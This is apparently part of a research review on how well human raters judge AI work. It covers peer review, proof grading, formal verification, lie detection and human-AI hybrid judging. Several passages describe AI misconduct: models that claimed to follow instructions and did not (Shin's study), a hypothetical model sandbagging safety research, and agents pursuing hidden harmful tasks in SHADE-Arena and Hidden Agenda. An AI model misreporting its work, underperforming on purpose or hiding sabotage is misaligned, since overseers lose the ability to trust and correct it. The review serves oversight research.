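A score near 100% is unrealistic on this task because the gold label is the result that the paper reported. Some reported results are surprising or would not replicate, and an expert who makes a sensible prediction will get those wrong. Participants also saw no data, so they would probably judge claims better with the evidence in front of them.

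Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% on the same pairs. Each model's choice was the version whose words it gave higher probabilities overall. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract, not just spotting traces of editing. They may not use it as a scientist would, since *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench.

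People and models often found different pairs difficult. The correlation between human and model difficulty averaged 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. Part of this difference is noise, because each pair received only about five human answers. Even so, Luo and colleagues report that combining human and machine judgments on BrainBench works better than either alone. The follow-up study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used 100 pairs written by GPT-4, on which people trailed the models by a smaller margin.

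### Finding flaws in a paper

Peer reviewers have the full paper and know the field, but they have to find the problems themselves. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers (*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*). The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

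Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no difference to how well they did, and neither did requiring them to sign their reports. One group reviewed the paper in the usual way without knowing about the experiment, and its results did not differ significantly from the other groups', so the low scores don't seem to come from people taking a test less seriously than real work.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger experiment with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They sent every reviewer the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine. Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for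 the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

Reviewers noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. A favourable review is therefore weak evidence that a paper has no serious flaws.

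As with the planted security flaws, these detection rates don't put reviewers near chance, and neither study's main results include false alarms.

Schroter and colleagues tested two short training courses for reviewers, one face-to-face and one self-taught, and both had only small effects. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. It also concludes that emailing reviewers a reminder to use a checklist probably makes little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods.

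A checklist can work when the question is whether a paper contains a particular piece of information. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers used an online tool to check clinical trial reports for inadequate reporting, and were more accurate than the journals' usual process. A missing explanation of how patients were assigned to treatments is easier to notice than bias in a method that the report does describe.

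Journals use several reviewers, which partly makes up for the errors each one misses. If each reviewer finds 29% of the major errors and their misses are independent, three reviewers together will find about 64% (1 − 0.71³). A real panel would find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

### Scientists judging AI and human reviews

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. Each scientist worked on papers in their own specialty and also picked the best and worst human reviewers of each paper.

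| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct criticisms were important. In the right-hand column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged about nine. They consider this a stricter standard for the AI systems, but the limit may have helped the AI reviewers, since a reviewer who has to choose five points can leave out the weakest. All three models are older than the best models available now.

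For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. But they called most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts and was 0.82.

If both scientists were equally strict, the agreement rate and the kappa together imply that each called about 11% of criticisms incorrect, and that when one did, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Experts evidently agree on most good criticisms, but one expert's judgment that a criticism is wrong is much less reliable. The two scientists also agreed on significance, which had three levels, only 59.9% of the time.

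The scientists' comments help explain why these judgments are difficult. They complained most often that the AI reviewers ignored the norms of a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing the details needed to reproduce its analysis. The details were missing, but the expert explained that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep them internal. A rater from another field would probably have accepted the criticism.

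Other mistakes were easier to check. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, and the expert pointed to the lines describing the correction. A rater without special knowledge could have found those lines by reading the paper carefully.

The AI reviewers also did work that people often skip, such as reading the code submitted with a paper. One expert was impressed by this and said they don't regularly do it themselves because it takes so long. About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct.

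Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper. Each reviewer left out most of what the others noticed, which is a good reason to use several.

Overall verdicts on papers vary too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, each would have rejected 75% of the other's choices, so the committees agreed more often than they would have by chance but were far from consistent.

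### Using experts who can only rule answers out

An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist might be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the problem isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from judgments like this.

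The method requires multiple-choice questions in which each option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the researcher picks one of the specialists at random and asks only whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A yes gives the researcher the right answer, and a no rules out that option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

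Suppose there are *K* options and the AI's accuracy is *A*. Among the questions with a ruled-out option, consider how often that option is the one the AI chose, and call this rate *r*. It never happens when the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, its answer is one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, so the specialist has ruled it out with a probability of 1/(*K* − 1). Therefore

*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1),

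and rearranging gives

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*.

With four options and a rate of 10%, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. The AI is wrong on 30% of the questions, and the specialists catch a third of those mistakes. The method therefore measures the system's overall accuracy well but leaves most of its wrong answers undetected.

The specialists never need to see the AI's answer or its argument for it, so a persuasive wrong answer can't sway them. Wen and colleagues found that such answers did sway raters who read a trained model's arguments.

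Ruling out an option provides less information than giving the right answer. To match the precision of *n* full answers, a researcher needs *n* × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) ruled-out options, where *K* is the number of options per question and *A* is the accuracy. Matching 100 full answers takes about 386 ruled-out options at 70% accuracy with four options per question, and about 7,100 at 20% accuracy with 16. Yin and colleagues recommend combining the estimate from ruled-out options with the estimate from any available full answers, and giving more weight to the more precise one.

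Specialists' mistakes also have a large effect on the estimate. Suppose 5% of the options they rule out are actually correct, and these mistakes are unrelated to the AI's choices. In the example above, the AI's answer would then match the ruled-out option 13% of the time instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 61%. The specialists therefore have to be very reliable within their own fields, and Cohen's kappa in the peer-review study is a reason to doubt that they are.

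Yin and colleagues haven't tested this with real specialists. They generated the experts' responses from known correct answers, so the simulated experts never made a mistake. On a set of medical exam questions, a small OpenAI model was right 92.7% of the time, and the combined method estimated 91.9%. On a small set of Japanese financial reports sorted into 16 industries, ruled-out options alone gave an estimate of about 11%, compared with 19% from full answers, and the standard deviation was about 16 points. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they don't show that doctors or analysts would provide labels this accurate.

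### Grading proofs written in prose

Mathematicians can in principle check a proof using only what is written in it, so proofs should be among the easiest expert answers to judge. In Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues' *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that AI models wrote in ordinary mathematical prose. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked 43% of the proofs as correct.

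Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong a share *p* of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904.

This gives an error rate of *p* ≈ 0.05 per judge, or 95% accuracy, which is far above chance. But the estimate makes the generous assumption that judges err independently. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and if judges tend to overlook the same errors, the true error rate is higher.

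The judges also often had an official solution to compare with the proof, and they could decline to grade a proof that was too complicated. After the first several hundred proofs, they saw an AI-written summary that pointed out possible gaps. The judges said these summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries didn't change how often the judges agreed with the grades given by the model that wrote them. About 84% of the problems were at high-school level.

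Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, so raters usually have to find out for themselves whether a proof has failed.

Agreement falls when experts judge advanced work in more detail. Several evaluators graded 18 of the questions in *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Applying the same formula to 66.7% would give each evaluator an error rate of about 21%. This estimate is very rough because the evaluators may have differed over what counts as a logical error, and the project's main graders knew their own questions better. Two experts who judged graduate-level graph theory for *GTBench* (2026) also agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.52.

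Researchers deal with the difficulty of judging expert answers by adding more checks. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training, who spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. Each worked only on problems in the areas they publish in. Two evaluators graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

AI graders can help, but they also make mistakes. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's marks on 840 AI solutions correlated highly with human experts' marks. The grader sometimes seemed to catch details that people had overlooked, but it also missed some high-level errors and marked down correct but unusual solutions. The researchers recommend using it alongside human graders.

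All of these studies measure agreement between graders. None compares experts' verdicts on research-level AI proofs with an independent record of which proofs are correct, so the experts' accuracy on such proofs is unknown.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A formal proof spares human raters the longest part of the job, which is checking each step. The author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Fatigue and confident wording don't affect this check.

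Until recently, AI models were much worse at writing formal proofs than prose proofs. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues reported that the best model they tested could prove almost 83% of a set of university competition problems in prose, while the best formal model proved less than 19% of the collection those problems came from.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 16 years to read at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the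 proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed the result with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. According to the Riemann hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2, except for the known zeros at the negative even integers. A formal version has to define the function correctly and exclude exactly those zeros. If someone mistakenly restricted the statement to numbers with a real part greater than 1, Lean would accept an easy proof, because the function has no zeros there. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis.

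Such mistakes occur in practice. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), people translated mathematical problems and their solutions into formal proofs, some of them with AI tools. A few got the statement wrong but proved their own version correctly. One problem was to find every whole number *x* for which 12*x* leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 15. The answer is all numbers of the form 5*n* + 2. One participant proved that every solution has this form but not that every number of this form is a solution, an omission Lean could not detect.

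Another participant left gaps marked "sorry", a placeholder that lets Lean continue past a missing step. A reviewer can find these gaps automatically, along with any extra assumptions a proof relies on. Checking the meaning of a statement takes a person who understands the mathematics, but usually involves reading far less than the whole proof. The study had only three or four participants for each problem and condition, too few to show how accurately people do this. A statement that mathematicians wrote and examined before anyone had a proof is safer than one a model writes together with its proof, because the model could adjust its statement to make the proof easier.

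## Detecting deception

Deception is an attempt to create a false belief in someone else. A person who sincerely repeats a mistake is not being deceptive. People can deceive without saying anything false, as when a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident and the seller, who knows a previous owner crashed it, truthfully answers, "I've driven it for two years without a scratch."

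When raters judge code, summaries or proofs, they mostly look for errors. That would not help the buyer here, because checking the seller's sentence would only confirm that it is true. To recognize the deception, the buyer would need to know what the seller believes and what impression the seller wants to give, and the message doesn't include either.

Even a direct lie can be true by accident. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) describes someone who doesn't believe that the Earth goes round the Sun but writes that it does to seem well informed. The writer is being deceptive, but a fact-checker would find no error.

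Researchers disagree about whether AI models have beliefs or intentions, so a study of AI deception may compare a model's report of its actions with a record of those actions.

### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 papers and other reports, in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged messages of about 52 seconds from 16 strangers. Half of the messages were usually lies, so guessing would score 50%. The judges, mostly college students, had no training or special equipment.

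People trying to detect deception were right 54% of the time, a chance-corrected score of 0.08. An average that gives more weight to the more precise studies has a 95% interval of 53.3% to 53.6%. People do better than guessing but fall well below the 60% cutoff for near-chance accuracy. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges scored above 60%, and the best group scored 73%.

The judges also showed truth bias, a tendency to believe what they were told. They called about 57% of the messages true, and recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, which suggests that they differed mainly in how suspicious they were. D-prime, which measures the ability to tell lies from truths independently of suspicion, averaged 0.24, about half its value at the near-chance line.

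Bond and DePaulo are less pessimistic than these figures suggest. They point out that judges' advantage over guessing, measured against the differences between judges, is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. But judges differ little from one another, so even a small advantage looks large on that scale. The comparison shows that the ability to detect deception is real and fairly consistent, but it gives no reason to rely on one person's verdict about one message.

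Truth bias has several possible explanations. Bond and DePaulo argue that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because this implies the speaker is a liar, which is a serious accusation. The communication researcher Timothy Levine proposes in his truth-default theory that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. This habit is sensible when most of what they hear is honest.

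It also means that accuracy depends on the share of messages that are lies. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, in which accuracy rose steadily with the share of honest messages. Levine and Serota's *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) therefore reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with attention to the even mix of truths and lies that most experiments use.

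Judges' accuracy can change with the share of messages that are honest, even if their skill does not. In Bond and DePaulo's review, judges recognized an average of 61% of truths and 47% of lies. At those rates, they would score about 60% when nine messages in ten are honest and 48% when nine in ten are lies. In the first case, out of 1,000 messages, they would correctly flag 47 of the 100 lies but also wrongly flag 351 of the 900 honest messages, so only 12% of the flagged messages would be lies. A rater looking for rare deception by an AI system would have the same problem.

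### Facts and context instead of demeanour

Most people say they can recognize liars by their behavior. According to *Deception detection research*, a philosophy paper on trusting what others say, 64% of people in one survey volunteered that liars avert their gaze, and 28% said liars are nervous. Fewer than 1% mentioned that a liar might have a motive or might later confess.

Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) concludes that people detect lies poorly mainly because liars' behaviour gives only weak clues, rather than because people look for the wrong signs. Teaching people which signs to look for would therefore help only a little.

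A speaker's appearance also reveals little about whether they are lying. In Bond and DePaulo's comparison of formats, judges averaged 50.5% accuracy with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both. In experiments that compared formats directly, people did better with written transcripts than with silent video, and about as well as they did with sound. Raters who read an AI's messages therefore lose very little by having no face or voice to judge.

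People seem to catch lies differently outside the laboratory. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes a 2002 experiment in which Levine and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had detected. Most had relied on evidence or a confession. Accuracy in experiments also rises when judges know something about the subject. In a 2001 study, college students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. Levine says useful context can raise accuracy to as much as 75%, a chance-corrected score of 0.50.

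In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) recommends ignoring demeanour altogether, because some honest people, including some autistic people, seem evasive, and some liars are friendly, confident and full of detail. He advises interviewers to investigate first, ask questions whose answers they can check, and revise their verdict as evidence arrives.

Judging whether a claim is plausible also takes background knowledge. Levine gives the example of a paper that reports 36% accuracy at detecting lies. Anyone can see that this is low, but a reader who knows the field will also doubt it, because it is three standard deviations below the average in Bond and DePaulo's review and few theories predict accuracy below chance. A lay rater reading an AI's account of specialist work usually lacks the knowledge needed to raise such doubts.

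The evidence that context helps is much thinner than the evidence for the 54% average. The 75% is the top of a range in Levine's summary of several experiments, and the gain comes from giving judges information that bears on the answer. That gain should carry over to AI only where raters can get similar information, such as a record of the system's actions. Context can also fail against someone who misleads with only true statements, since every fact the rater checks will be correct.

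### Software that looks for lies

Researchers have also trained software to recognize lies from their wording. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of this work, covers 25 years of research and pools results from 3,653 detectors and 97 datasets. The detectors averaged 74.4% accuracy on an even mix of truths and lies.

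| Method | Accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Software that counts a single feature of the wording | 55.2% | 0.10 |
| Standard interviews | 56% | 0.12 |
| Counting details that someone could verify | 59.7% | 0.19 |
| Scoring statements by hand against set criteria | 70% | 0.40 |
| Interviews that make lying mentally harder | 71% | 0.42 |
| Trained software | 74.4% | 0.49 |

Three quite different methods reach 70% to 75% accuracy, which Loconte and colleagues suggest is a ceiling. More advanced software has barely improved accuracy. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without training them for the task, scored about one percentage point lower than simple statistical models.

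The ceiling on accuracy may be due as much to poor data as to the difficulty of the task. Only 36 of the 289 reports in the review used statements that researchers could verify as true or false. In another 75, the researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the impressions of human raters. People detect lies at close to chance, so labels based on their impressions are a poor standard for measuring accuracy.

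The 74.4% figure may also be too high. About a quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. Software can do well on these by telling the two groups of writers apart, even if it has learned nothing about lying. Fewer than a quarter of the detectors were tested on data from a separate source, where predicted accuracy was 4.7 points lower. Loconte and colleagues cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell to chance when a detector trained on one kind of lie, such as a false opinion, was tested on another, such as a false statement of intent.

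Velutharambath and colleagues studied lying separately from falsehood. They asked people to write arguments in favour of given statements, some true and some false, and to report whether they believed the statements. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. The collection, DeFaBel, has two German parts and one English part. For the two later parts, people reported their beliefs before and after writing, in case arguing for a statement had changed their minds.

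The usual verbal signs of lying, such as fewer details or fewer uses of "I", had almost no relationship to deception in these texts. Simple classifiers, trained language models and large general-purpose models all performed near chance, although some had done well on older datasets. The large models tended to call most arguments honest, and bigger ones did too. When asked to reason step by step, they were biased towards calling texts deceptive instead. When the models explained their verdicts, they often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty, but the experiment had removed that clue.

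DeFaBel is an unusual test of deception because the researchers assigned the writers a position to argue, and little depended on whether anyone believed them. People who lie to protect themselves might leave more traces in their writing. The study is good evidence that no set of words marks every kind of lie, but weaker evidence that serious lies leave no trace.

Giving a language model expert knowledge about lying doesn't seem to help it detect lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements from five datasets, including courtroom testimony, hotel reviews and interviews with people who denied cheating. The models judged each statement with and without access to the main academic works on each of seven theories of deception, for a total of 39,200 judgments. They were right 54.5% of the time with the theories and 54.6% without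 them, almost the same as the human average.

The theories did change how suspicious the models were. They called 88.1% of statements true when given texts on truth-default theory, but only 32.2% when given texts on the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a warning sign. Instructions to human raters could easily have the same effect, changing how often they accuse someone of lying without making them better at distinguishing lies from true statements. The models could not look for outside evidence or obtain a confession, which Levine considers the two best ways to detect a lie.

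### Reading an AI's account of its work

Nearly all of this research concerns lies told by people. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether people can tell from an AI assistant's messages whether it followed instructions about how to do a task. For example, an auditor might tell the assistant to open each file individually. The assistant agrees, and a log records what it does. In 60 sessions with six models, all now old, the models never followed the prescribed method under the default wording, although they said they would in at least 90% of cases.

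Whether this is deception is debatable. Under the default wording, a single correction during the session made the models comply in all 30 sessions, which looks more like a bad habit than a determined effort to mislead. Shin makes no claim about what the models understand. The user ends up with a false belief either way, so the sessions are still a useful test for raters.

Ten volunteers without special expertise read the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions, without the logs, and judged whether the AI had genuinely complied, partly complied or only claimed to. Shin left one volunteer out of the main results because that person had information about the tools the models had used. The other nine hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement. With all ten, kappa was 0.07. The AI had complied in 15 of the 29 items, and the majority verdict was wrong on all 15.

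That last result shows that the volunteers failed to recognize honest reports, not that they believed dishonest ones. A group that distrusted everything would also have got all 15 honest reports wrong, and might have done well on the other 14, for which the main results give no matching figure. Kappa doesn't show how accurately the volunteers judged those 14, since it only measures agreement.

How surprising the result is also depends on what "majority" means. If it means at least five of the nine volunteers, random guessing among three answers would produce a correct majority on about two of the 15, and on none of them about 10% of the time. If it means the most popular answer, random guessing would get about four right, and none less than 1% of the time. In that case, the volunteers probably shared a misleading impression or a general distrust.

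In Shin's study, nine people each judged the same 29 items. Shin argues that the resulting 261 observations are enough, but because they all concern the same items, they are worth far fewer independent judgments. Shin also designed the task to be difficult and acknowledges that experts might do better. The study is best read as a small demonstration that lay people can struggle with this kind of judgment, and it can't be used to estimate how accurate they are.

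The paper also makes a much stronger claim, that no person or AI could ever detect the problem reliably from text alone. Its mathematical argument covers only the part of a model's behaviour that the text does not predict, and depends on the assumption that this part is independent of the text. Almost by definition, then, reading the text won't reveal it. The argument does not establish how much of the behaviour the text does predict, which is what a rater needs to know.

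Shin's results suggest that the text contains some useful information. Six AI models judged the same 29 items and averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, with a best score of 60%. Guessing would give about 33%. Corrected for chance, the best score is 0.40, well above the near-chance line. Automatic scoring based on the logs was at least 95% accurate on a simpler two-way version of the question. If a log exists, a rater should use it instead of judging the assistant's sincerity.

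In Shi and colleagues' larger study, lay raters did no better than guessing at judging whether an assistant's final message was deceptive. Many more experiments have tested whether people can recognize deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that pass for real. A review of 56 papers on this is titled *As good as chance*. But recognizing a deepfake differs from recognizing a misleading explanation, because the explanation may openly come from an AI and still mislead.

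### Comparing many cases

A log can show whether a model opened a file, but a model that deliberately does poor work can leave much the same log as one for which the task is too hard. Reading one attempt closely may never reveal whether the poor work was deliberate, but comparing many attempts can show a pattern.

Suppose a company suspects that its model holds back on safety research. It gives the model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10% of the items described as safety research and 16% of the others, and never says that it is doing worse work.

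In this example, a single failure is almost no evidence that the model is holding back, however carefully a reviewer reads it, because the model fails most items either way. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the model is holding back, and that it would fail 90% of items if it were and 84% if it weren't. Seeing it fail one item should raise the reviewer's estimate only from 50% to about 52%.

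The difference in averages is much more informative. A drop from 16% to 10% means the model completes over a third fewer items. Detecting a gap this size with 80% power takes about 490 independent items under each description, and more if several items belong to the same task.

Matching the tasks makes it less likely that the safety work is harder. The company could also give the same tasks to another model. If that model showed no gap, the description would probably not be making the tasks harder. Even then, the company could not tell from the averages why the first model does worse. The model might be responding to something in the description unrelated to safety, such as an unfamiliar term.

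The comparison cannot show which failures were deliberate, so it is little help to a reviewer who has to accept or reject one piece of work. It also works only if someone suspects the right difference and tests for it. If the model held back equally on both kinds of work, the two averages would match.

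## The same raters on nine task sets, alone and with AI help

The studies of code, summaries, science and deception used different raters, time limits and pay, so differences between their scores may have little to do with the tasks. Xu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving questions from nine sources to one pool of lay raters. They also tested two kinds of AI help on the questions where the AI had the least confidence in its answers.

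### Accuracy without help

The researchers assembled 1,886 questions and used Prolific, a website for paid online studies, to recruit 420 people with experience evaluating AI. Each person answered about 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question, and was paid £15 an hour. Raters could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of the "unaided" answers may have been written with help from a chatbot.

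For comparison, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. The table covers the 60% of questions they kept for testing. The last column gives the accuracy of individual raters, corrected for guessing.

| Set | Task | Guess rate | One rater | Majority of three | GPT-5-mini | Chance-corrected score, one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
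| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | About 0% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 98.3% | n/a |
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that need a web search | About 0% | 58.5% | 69.4% | 86.7% | n/a |
| QuALITY, hard half | Questions about a long text | 25% | 51.5% | 61.1% | 80.6% | 0.35 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 25% | 38.3% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 0.18 |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | Varies | 24.0% | 29.7% | 61.6% | n/a |
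| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | Varies | 9.5% | 12.5% | 19.3% | n/a |
| Hidden Agenda | Is this chatbot tutor suspicious? | 50% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 0.56 |
| Web of Lies | Is this question-answering assistant suspicious? | 50% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 0.47 |
| SHADE-Arena | Is this office agent suspicious? | 50% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% | −0.12 |

BIG-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam both mix free-text and multiple-choice questions, so neither has a single guess rate.

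Only GPQA and SHADE-Arena fall below the near-chance line of 0.2. The GPQA score could be too high, because the correct answer was always the first option. However, raters picked the first option only 20.9% of the time on other multiple-choice sets, so they don't seem to have generally favored it.

The deception scores are harder to interpret because about two-thirds of the transcripts in each set were deceptive. Balanced accuracy would correct for this, but Xu and colleagues report only overall accuracy. If the test questions had the same mix as the full sets, balanced accuracy must lie between 69% and 83% on Hidden Agenda and between about 60% and 80% on Web of Lies, and it can't exceed 58% on SHADE-Arena. Raters were therefore near chance or worse on SHADE-Arena, whichever answer they favoured, and clearly above chance on Hidden Agenda.

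Raters answer the same question in all three sets, "Is the AI assistant's behavior suspicious?", yet majority accuracy ranges from 83% to 42%. Tasks that involve deception evidently vary widely in difficulty. In Hidden Agenda, a chatbot posing as a tutor tries to get the user to click a suspicious link, run some code or find a researcher's email address, which are odd requests in a lesson about gardening. In SHADE-Arena, the harmful step may be one payment or email among many routine ones, and a rater has to compare each action with the agent's instructions.

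How the researchers built the sets can also affect accuracy. Another AI model wrote most of each innocent conversation in Hidden Agenda, so raters may have noticed a difference in style. In SHADE-Arena, an agent that tried its harmful task and failed counted as innocent, so a rater who flagged the attempt would be marked wrong.

### Choosing between people and the AI by confidence

If people and AI models make different mistakes, a system that chose the better answer to each question would be more accurate than either. Xu and colleagues tried to build such a system, using each side's confidence to choose between their answers. They excluded SimpleQA because the AI was almost always right on it. Their method, called hybridization, has four steps.

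1. GPT-5-mini states its confidence each time it answers, and the researchers average the figures attached to its most common answer. They do the same for the raters who gave the majority answer.
2. On 40% of the questions, they compare stated confidence with actual accuracy and convert one into the other. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a stated 90% becomes 70%.
3. On the same questions, they search for the cut-off that produces the most correct answers. Above it, the system uses the AI's answer, and below it, the raters' answer.
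4. They apply the conversion and the cut-off to the other 952 questions.

They also tried a second cut-off for the raters' confidence, and a rule that sent a question to the raters only if they were more confident than the AI. The best versions scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the raters' majority. The gain over the AI alone is four questions out of 952, three of them from FACTS Search.

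The AI and the raters were both right on 390 of the test questions, only the AI was right on 266, only the raters were right on 85, and neither was right on 211. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have scored 77.8%, 8.9 points more than the AI alone. But the system sent the raters only nine of the 85 questions that only they got right.

The AI's confidence failed to pick out the 85 questions that only the raters got right, because it was even lower on those that both got wrong. Xu and colleagues found that, after conversion, it averaged 65% on the first group and 52% on the second. A low cut-off mostly hands the raters questions that are hard for everyone, and a higher one also hands over many that the AI would have answered correctly. Even the best cut-off chosen with hindsight would have scored only 69.5%. On the three deception sets, the AI's confidence was about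 the same whether its answer was right or wrong, so no cut-off could have worked.

The effect of sending a group of questions to people depends on who is better at that group:

change in overall accuracy = share of questions sent × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those questions).

The researchers looked separately at 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident within each set. The raters' majority was right on 35.2% of them and the AI on 37.7%, so sending them all to people would not have improved accuracy.

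The 8.9 points also overstate what the raters knew that the AI didn't. If two people answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins, at least one of them is right 75% of the time, so a perfect chooser would seem to benefit from their different strengths even though neither knew the answer. On SHADE-Arena, only the raters were right on 21.9% of questions, the largest share of any task set. Given the accuracy rates of the raters and the AI, that share would have been about 18% if their answers had been unrelated.

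The study was too small to measure such a slight benefit, and its result is compatible with no benefit. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points, barely more than the 5% chance of detecting a gain when there is none. They had planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on the larger gain in an earlier fact-checking study, but used 40% of their questions to set up the system.

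### Showing raters two possible answers

The researchers tested both kinds of help on the questions with the lowest AI confidence, using new raters from the same pool. The table shows how many of the 122 test questions the majority got right.

| Set | Questions | No help | Two AI answers shown | Question split into parts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
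| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

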